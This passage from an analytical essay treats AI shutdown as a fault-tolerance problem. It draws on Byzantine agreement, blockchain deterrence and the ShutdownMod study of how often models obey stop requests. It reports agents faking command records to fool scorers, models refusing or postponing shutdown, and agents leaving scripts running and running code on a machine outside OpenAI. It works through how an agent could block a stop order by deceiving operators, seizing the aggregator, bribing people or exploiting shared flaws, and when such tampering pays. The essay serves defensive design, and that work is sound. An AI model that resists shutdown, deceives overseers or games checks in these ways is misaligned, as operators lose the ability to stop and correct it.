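A channel is honest if it delivers what the operator sends, whatever the operator's reasons for sending it. An agent that convinces the operator that nothing is wrong therefore doesn't have to corrupt any of the seven channels, because the operator won't send a stop order. In the Byzantine generals problem, a deceived commander still counts as loyal. An agent could deceive the operator with false records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined, agents had made the record show one command while a different one ran. The tests were small, and the false records were aimed at an automated scorer rather than at people, but they would also have misled an operator who relied on them. Threats could also prevent a stop order. Requiring several people to watch the agent helps only if it can't mislead or intimidate enough of them to prevent a stop order,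 so the designer needs a limit on the number of corrupted people as well as corrupted channels.

An agent that controls the only aggregator doesn't need to corrupt any channels. In the OpenAI incident, the agents put much of their joint effort into this sort of target, looking for ways to alter the automated scorer, the records they thought it would read, and the programs they were supposed to be attacking. They found no general method in the period METR studied, and they were partly trying to fool a check that they had inferred from a published paper but that OpenAI never ran. Installing several aggregators removes the single target, but the designer must then justify a limit on how many can be corrupted. The voting software can also have bugs, as deVadoss and Artzt note. The designer's main advantage is that an aggregator can be very simple. A device that counts to four needs no AI and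 hardly any software, so it is much easier to inspect and isolate than the monitors that report to it.

### When the agent receives the order

Agreement theorems guarantee nothing about a faulty receiver. A traitor can receive a clear order, hear every other general confirm it, and disobey without violating the theorems. If the stop order goes to the agent, and the agent is supposed to shut itself down, the shutdown depends on the agent's loyalty. This arrangement failed when OpenClaw kept deleting emails despite repeated commands to stop.

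*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models obey a stop request that has reached them. Theorems by Thornley, one of the researchers, suggest that many agents would have a reason to resist. The researchers took recordings of agents partway through a task, inserted a stop request, and gave a model the conversation up to that point. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or ask for the request's signature to be checked. If it asked for the check, a controller outside the model verified the signature and reported the result, and the model then had to decide what to do. The researchers blocked any task commands the models issued.

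The tasks came from three collections: SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, in which they work through a command line; and SWE-chat, which consists of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. Seven models each received six versions of the request at ten points in each of 50 tasks per collection, for a total of 63,000 tests. The versions included a plain instruction to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, and a warning that the task had nearly used up its budget.

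A response was non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or kept working. The overall non-compliance rate was 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues also ran about 300 tests per model on each of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench with unsigned requests and no way to check them. The table gives the percentage of non-compliant responses.

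| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, without | SWE-chat, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
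| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 0.0 |

The signature check appears to help a great deal, but the two conditions used different counting rules. A reply that contained neither a decision nor any attempted work counted as undecided with the check and as non-compliant without it. An operator mainly wants to know whether the agent stopped, so the next table compares how often it did so on Terminal-Bench. The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers hid an unauthorised halt request in files and query results that the agent read during its task.

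| Model | Did not stop, with check (%) | Did not stop, without check (%) | Stopped by a planted request (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1 | 23.0 | 1 |

Six of the seven models still stopped more often when they could check the signature, but DeepSeek stopped much less often. A fifth of its replies with the check contained neither a decision nor any work, so it may have been having trouble with the reply format rather than resisting being stopped.

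Planted requests can cause the opposite error, a false shutdown. Gemini, which usually obeyed genuine requests, also obeyed 26 of 32 planted ones, while Qwen ignored every planted request and nearly half of the genuine ones. Without a way to tell who sent a request, a model faces much the same trade-off between missed and false shutdowns as a designer choosing a voting threshold. The samples are small, and Biyani and colleagues report planted requests only for runs without the signature check, so it is unclear how many false shutdowns the check would have prevented. The result also shows that text in the material a model is examining can change its decision, which matters for AI monitors.

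Models sometimes disobeyed requests even after the controller had confirmed that they were genuine. Such cases made up 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, 25 per cent on SWE-bench and 11 per cent on Terminal-Bench, but under 1 per cent of all SWE-chat tests. Qwen disobeyed 5.4 per cent of the SWE-chat requests it had verified and 12.3 per cent of the rest. Because the models chose whether to verify, the difference doesn't show that verification made them more obedient.

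The models gave mostly mundane reasons. Some put the task first or cited work that was nearly done. Kimi verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Other models questioned whether the request was real, often without using the check. In just over half of the non-compliant SWE-bench responses, the model gave no reason and continued the work. In about a fifth of the SWE-chat cases, the model agreed to stop but chose the postpone command, which looks more like confusion than resistance but still leaves the operator with a running agent.

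ShutdownMod measures compliance with a request that has already arrived. Its agents had no opportunity to tamper with the channels, so it doesn't test whether they would. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never ordering a stop would score as fully compliant. They cite an earlier experiment by Schlatter and others in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. A "stop" response in ShutdownMod also doesn't prove that the process would have ended for good.

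Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models rate how much the conversations looked like evaluations, on a scale from 0 to 1. SWE-bench averaged 0.95 and Terminal-Bench 0.98. SWE-chat averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same two models gave to records of real use, so its results may be a better guide to behaviour outside tests.

Redundant channels can't compensate for a disobedient receiver. If each of seven channels independently loses one signed order in a hundred, all seven lose the same order about once in 10¹⁴ attempts. But if the receiving agent disobeys 3.6 per cent of the time, the overall rate on Terminal-Bench, about one shutdown in 28 still fails.

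The actuator therefore has to be outside the agent. A designer can still ask the agent to save its work and stop cleanly, then cut the power after a minute whatever it answers. The shutdown must also stop everything the agent has started. In the OpenAI incident, some agents left scripts that sent information to the others after the agents that left them had finished, and some ran code on a compromised machine outside OpenAI. Ending an agent's own process would not have stopped those scripts or that code.

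## What it costs the agent to corrupt enough channels

A designer who can't prove that the agent will corrupt at most f channels may still be able to estimate what it would cost the agent to corrupt each one. The designer then has to ask whether corrupting enough channels would cost more than the agent can spend or would gain.

Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, take this approach to blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers keep in step. They argue that the chance of a deliberate attack is meaningless without a model of its cost. Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024), in *STAKESURE*, count a system as safe if the least an attacker must spend to break it exceeds the most the attacker could gain.

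### The cheapest flipping set

Suppose that corrupting the seven channels takes the agent 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 units of some limited resource, such as money or computing time. Suppose also that the agent must attack each channel separately, and that silencing a channel takes as many units as forging an order on it.

If the aggregator stops the agent when any four of the seven channels deliver an order, the agent must block four channels to keep running. The cheapest four cost 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7. If the operator signs its orders, one valid copy is enough, so the agent must block all seven channels, which costs 33.

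The table gives the costs for unsigned orders when the aggregator requires k copies.

| Copies required (k) | Cost of blocking a real order | Cost of forging an order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 12 |
| 6 | 2 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 33 |

The two errors trade off one for one in the number of channels the agent must corrupt, but not in the cost of corrupting them. Lowering k from 4 to 3 adds 5 to the agent's cost of causing a missed shutdown and takes only 3 off its cost of causing a false one.

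Given these costs, a limit on what the agent can spend would justify a value of f. An agent that can spend at most 6 units can corrupt three channels but not four, so f = 3 is a safe assumption. With one more unit, it could corrupt a fourth channel and defeat the majority rule.

For monitors, the lowest-cost flipping set also depends on what they report. In the earlier example, the agent could prevent the alarm by corrupting any two of the five monitors with honest scores of 50 or more. If the two lowest-cost monitors are the ones that scored below 50, corrupting them doesn't prevent the alarm, and the agent must corrupt the next two at a cost of 2 + 3 = 5. If the two lowest-cost monitors are among the five, the cost is only 2. If all seven monitors call for a stop, the cost is 7. An agent that can choose when to act needs only enough budget to cover the lowest of these costs.

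### What the agent gains

As before, let U be the value to the agent of the future it expects if it keeps running, and P the value of the future it expects after a shutdown. Both are now in the same units as the costs. Blocking a shutdown order that has already gone out is worth U − P to the agent. If the agent acts earlier, when it expects an order with probability p, blocking is worth only p(U − P).

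Suppose U − P is 50 and p is 10 per cent. Corrupting channels in advance is then worth 10 per cent of 50, or 5, which is less than the 7 it costs to defeat the majority rule. Once the operator orders a stop, the same attack is worth 50, so blocking all seven channels at a cost of 33 also becomes worthwhile if the agent has time. A system that looks safe before a stop order may therefore be unsafe after one.

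If the agent places no upper limit on the value of running, no finite cost will deter it. The designer must then rely on the agent's limited resources, such as the budget of 6 units. Another remedy is to use training methods that remove the motive to tamper, which reduces the gain instead of raising the cost.

### When extra channels help

With signed stop orders, each new channel that the agent must attack separately adds its full cost to the agent's total. Adding channels under a majority rule, however, can make the system cheaper to attack. Going from seven channels to nine raises the number the agent must silence from four to five. If the two new channels cost 13 each, the cheapest five cost 12 in total, up from 7 for the cheapest four of the original seven. If they cost 1 each, the total falls to 6.

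Strengthening the best channel doesn't help a majority rule either. Raising the cost of corrupting it from 13 to 100 leaves the total for the cheapest four at 7. The cheapest four of seven channels cost at most four-sevenths of the total, reaching that limit only if all seven cost the same. If the designer could spread the original 33 units evenly, defeating the majority rule would cost almost 19.

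These sums assume that the agent attacks each channel separately. Suppose instead that the four cheapest channels run the same software, and one exploit (a way to break in through a flaw) opens all four for 2 units. Defeating the majority rule then takes 2 units instead of 7, and blocking every copy of a signed order takes 2 + 5 + 8 + 13 = 28 instead of 33.

Signed orders lose little protection in this case because the exploit opens channels that were already easy to corrupt. If it opened the four channels that are hardest to corrupt for 2 units, the agent could block a signed order for 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6 units. If it opened all seven, signed orders would be no better protected than unsigned ones, and adding a hundred more channels with the same flaw would not add any protection.

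To find the lowest-cost flipping set when channels share flaws, a designer can list the known exploits, with the cost of each and the channels it opens, and search for the lowest-cost combination that opens enough channels. The total cost of that combination is only an upper limit on what the agent would have to spend. A successful test attack shows that corrupting a channel costs no more than the test did, but a failed one doesn't rule out a less costly attack.

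Extra channels also stop helping once some other attack is cheaper. If the agent can take over the aggregator for 10 units, it has no reason to spend 33 on blocking channels, and adding more channels doesn't raise the cost of the cheapest attack. Deceiving the operator might cost even less than 10. An expiring permission makes blocking useless to an agent that wants to keep running, but stealing the signing key might then cost it less than blocking the channels would have.

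### The price of a networked channel

Recent tests suggest that corrupting a channel on an ordinary company network may be cheap. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, without human help or a deliberately planted way in. The median cost in model usage was $168 for the newer model and $429 for the older one, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

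The conditions favoured the models. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. In a general description of its test networks earlier in 2026, AISI said they also lacked penalties for setting off alerts. The prices therefore leave out the risk of getting caught.

Better-protected targets probably take more effort to corrupt. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that the older of two models solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges in a test on real software and hardware, but none in the highest category.

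Estimates of how hard it is to corrupt networked channels also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every attempt on AISI's network, so a designer who had relied on its results would have greatly overestimated the difficulty. The difficulty of corrupting a radio receiver with no connection to the agent's servers depends much less on how well the latest model can hack. A single estimate should cover all channels that run through the same company network, as it does for channels behind one router.

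### Adversaries that fear detection

An agent may also hold back because it fears getting caught. Fujita and colleagues show that in secure message transmission over two-way channels, this fear can make perfect security possible even when the adversary controls all but one channel. If the adversary ignores the risk of detection, perfect security is possible only when it controls fewer than half of the channels.

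Their result depends on how the adversary ranks four outcomes. In each, it learns nothing about the message.

| Payoff | Message | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | lost | undetected |
| u₂ | arrives | none, or undetected |
| u₃ | lost | detected |
| u₄ | arrives | detected |

A "timid" adversary likes u₁ best and u₄ least, and may rank u₂ and u₃ in either order. A "strictly timid" adversary prefers u₂ to u₃, so it would rather let the message through than block it and get caught.

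Against a strictly timid adversary, one transmission is enough. The sender splits the message into one share per channel, so that the adversary learns nothing unless it reads every share. The receiver notices any change to the shares, except with a small probability δ, and then gets an error instead of the message. An adversary that tampers can therefore expect at most

δu₁ + (1 − δ)u₃.

It has no reason to tamper if this is no more than u₂, which means

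δ ≤ (u₂ − u₃) / (u₁ − u₃).

If the adversary is timid but not strictly so, Fujita and colleagues add a public channel, which anyone can read but nobody can alter or block. The protocol has three steps:

1. The sender sends a different random key on each ordinary channel.
2. The receiver publishes a short checksum of each key it received, using formulas chosen at random after the keys arrive.
3. The sender publishes a list of the keys that passed the check, along with the message masked by those keys.

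At least one of those keys travelled on an honest channel, so the adversary can't remove the mask. Tampering almost always exposes the adversary without stopping the message, which is the adversary's worst outcome. Without a public channel, no protocol works against every timid adversary that controls half the channels or more.

The three-step protocol's security depends little on the adversary's fear of getting caught. With seven channels and 64-bit checksums, the chance that a false key is accepted is below one in 10¹⁸, even if the adversary doesn't mind getting caught. That security comes mostly from the public channel, and an operator who had one could send the stop order on it. The other channels would be useful only for keeping the order secret.

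The one-step method relies on deterrence, so shutdown is a good test of it. Suppose the operator has ordered a stop. If the agent lets the order through, it shuts down and gets a payoff of u₂. If it blocks the order and is caught, it gets u₃. When the only penalty is shutdown, u₃ equals u₂, so the condition becomes δ ≤ 0 and any chance of escaping detection makes tampering worthwhile. If detection leads only to an investigation while the agent keeps running, the agent prefers getting caught to obeying.

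The operator could set the aggregator to stop the agent whenever it detects tampering. An attempt to block the order would then succeed only with probability δ, however the agent ranks the outcomes, because the protection comes from detection rather than deterrence. But like the k = 1 rule, this setting would let anyone who tampers with a single channel cause a false shutdown.

To deter an agent that has already received a stop order, the penalty for tampering must be worse than an ordinary shutdown. Suppose the operator usually restarts a stopped agent later, but permanently retires one that it catches tampering. If the agent values running without interruption at 100, a stop and restart at 20, and retirement at 0, it gains from tampering only if its chance of escaping detection is above 20 per cent. But an agent that cares only about its current task may see no difference between a restart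 and retirement, so the threat would not deter it.

### Tampering before any order

Before the operator orders a stop, the agent still has something to lose. Suppose that tampering always works if nobody detects it, and that detection always leads to shutdown. Let d be the chance of detection, and p the chance that the operator will later stop the agent if it leaves the channels alone. Tampering is worth

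(1 − d)U + dP,

and leaving the channels alone is worth

(1 − p)U + pP.

The difference is (p − d)(U − P). An agent that prefers to keep running therefore gains from tampering only if d, the chance of detection, is less than p, the chance of a later shutdown.

This condition doesn't depend on how much the agent values running. Even an agent that would accept any finite loss to keep running would leave the channels alone if tampering made shutdown more likely. If tampering also directly lowers the agent's utility by c, the agent benefits from it only if (p − d)(U − P) is more than c.

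With a 20 per cent chance of detection and a 5 per cent chance of a later shutdown, the agent does better to leave the channels alone. If it learns that the operator has become suspicious and the chance of a shutdown rises to 50 per cent, it does better to tamper. Deterrence is therefore weakest when the agent has most reason to expect a shutdown, for instance because it has already done something that the operator will discover. Once the operator orders the shutdown, its probability p is 1, and the agent gains from tampering unless detection is certain.

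The operator's response to tampering matters as much as the chance of noticing it. Suppose the operator shuts down a caught agent only one time in ten, and otherwise repairs the channels and lets it continue, with the same 5 per cent chance of a later stop. The agent then gains from tampering if the chance of detection is below about 34 per cent, compared with 5 per cent when detection always leads to shutdown. Unreliable tampering lowers this threshold to about 2.6 per cent if an undetected attack blocks the order only half the time and detection always leads to shutdown.

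Regular inspections can deter an agent even if each one rarely finds anything. If tampering has to stay in place, the agent exchanges the daily risk of a stop order for the daily risk of being caught. Suppose the operator has a 0.5 per cent chance of ordering a stop on any given day, and a daily inspection has a 1 per cent chance of finding the tampering. Tampering would then double the agent's daily risk of shutdown.

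The operator does not fully control the chance of detection, however. Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, consider an attacker that knows a detector's alarm threshold and can alter several sensors while staying below it. Their defence adds small changes to the system's control signals, chosen to separate the readings honest sensors could give from those the attacker would send. They tested it in simulations of a drone with corrupted satellite-navigation and laser sensors.

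An operator could do something similar by briefly adding a load to the agent's servers and checking which power meters register it. Tian and colleagues' method can extend trust to other channels only if the defender already knows that some sensors are secure.

### Penalties that need something to confiscate

Proof-of-stake blockchains make tampering costly by requiring deposits. Computers called validators vote on what to add to the ledger, and each validator's owner deposits money that the system can confiscate if the validator breaks the rules. Deb and colleagues at the blockchain company EigenLabs consider a system in which a third of the validators could together approve two conflicting versions of the ledger. Their owners would lose their deposits, so the attack costs a third of all the money deposited. Ethereum, the best-known proof-of-stake blockchain, held deposits worth about $33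 billion in June 2023, which would put the cost at around $11 billion.

Deb and colleagues show that, without confiscation, an outsider can bribe validators to attack a currency for almost nothing. Many people expected a weaker deterrent than confiscation to be enough, because a successful attack would destroy confidence in the currency and the attackers' own holdings would lose their value. But the outsider can promise each validator slightly more than its usual reward if it joins an attack that fails, and a token payment if the attack succeeds. A validator then earns slightly more by joining a failed attack than by refusing. If the attack succeeds, the currency becomes worthless to everyone, and only the validators that joined receive the payment. Joining is better in either case, so all the validators join, the attack succeeds, and the outsider pays only the token sums.

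A threat to shut down every agent if some of them tamper has the same weakness when the agents have separate interests. An agent that doesn't tamper still gets shut down if enough others do, so it gains nothing by refraining.

According to Budish and colleagues, a targeted penalty works only if honest parties receive proof of who broke the rules before the attackers can withdraw their money, and then agree on the penalty. If messages always arrive within a known time and honest parties stay online, a protocol can meet these requirements against attackers who hold less than two-thirds of the deposits. If delays have no known limit, penalties fail once attackers hold a third, because the attackers can withdraw their money before two honest groups discover that their decisions conflict. If honest parties may go offline, a protocol can't punish the attackers and spare honest parties once attackers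 hold half, because someone who arrives later can't tell which half was lying.

Shutdown fits these requirements badly because a channel that fails to deliver a stop order, unlike a validator that signs two conflicting votes, leaves no signed evidence against itself. Deb and colleagues similarly distinguish faults that software can prove, such as double signing, from faults that people have to resolve, such as censorship.

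An agent may also have nothing left to confiscate. If its only stake is its continued operation, it has already lost that stake once the operator orders a stop. If it has copied itself to a server outside the operator's control, the operator can no longer confiscate that stake.

### Rewards for betraying a coalition

Another approach is to pay attackers to turn on each other. *TRAP* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2022) divides the dishonest parties into t that may do anything and k "rational" ones that attack only for profit. Every party pays a deposit. A rational party that joins a conspiracy can then expose it, using the conspirators' conflicting signatures, before the fraud takes effect. Its reward is larger than its share of the fraud's proceeds would have been, and comes from the other conspirators' deposits. Parties first submit their evidence in encrypted form, so that an accomplice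 can't copy it and claim the reward.

Even with unpredictable delays, the protocol works if

n > max(3k/2 + 3t, 2(k + t)).

Seven parties can therefore tolerate one arbitrary liar and two rational conspirators, three in all instead of the usual two. The paper also gives an example of seven generals with two arbitrary traitors and one rational one, which slightly exceeds the formula's limit. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove that no protocol can tolerate a mixed coalition of a third or more of the parties without some reward of this kind.

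In *SNARE*, a later version, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh (2026) describe work in progress on systems with 5f + 1 parties. They calculate that rewards could protect against coalitions of up to about 73 per cent, with deposits below 0.5 per cent of what the coalition stands to gain. They also found that the original formula was stricter than necessary.

For coalitions of up to about 60 per cent, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh's method needs no deposits and no assumption about motives, because every decision requires a large majority. With eleven parties, a decision takes nine votes, so two conflicting decisions would require at least seven parties to vote for both. But three parties can prevent any decision by staying silent, and Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh assume that the coalition takes part. If eleven aggregators used this rule to order a stop, an agent that wanted to keep running would need to silence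 only three of them.

Rewards for betrayal also work only if the conspirators have separate interests. If one agent controls all the corrupted channels, it has no accomplice to betray it. Several copies of an agent may be no easier to turn against each other, since a copy that wants the same outcome as the others gains nothing by taking a reward and spoiling the plan. Another result by Fujita and colleagues has the same limitation. In it, adversaries may together control every channel, but it assumes that there are at least two of them, that they don't cooperate, and that each would like to see the others caught.

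The people and companies that run the channels have separate interests. The technician who takes the telephone call could lose their job, and the server company has a reputation to protect and could put up a deposit. Suppose the telephone is the channel that costs 3 units to corrupt, because the technician would ignore a stop order for that much. If the operator offers 10 units to anyone who reports a bribe and can prove it, the agent has to offer at least 10. The cheapest four channels then cost 9 instead of 7, and blocking every copy of a signed order costs 40 instead of 33.
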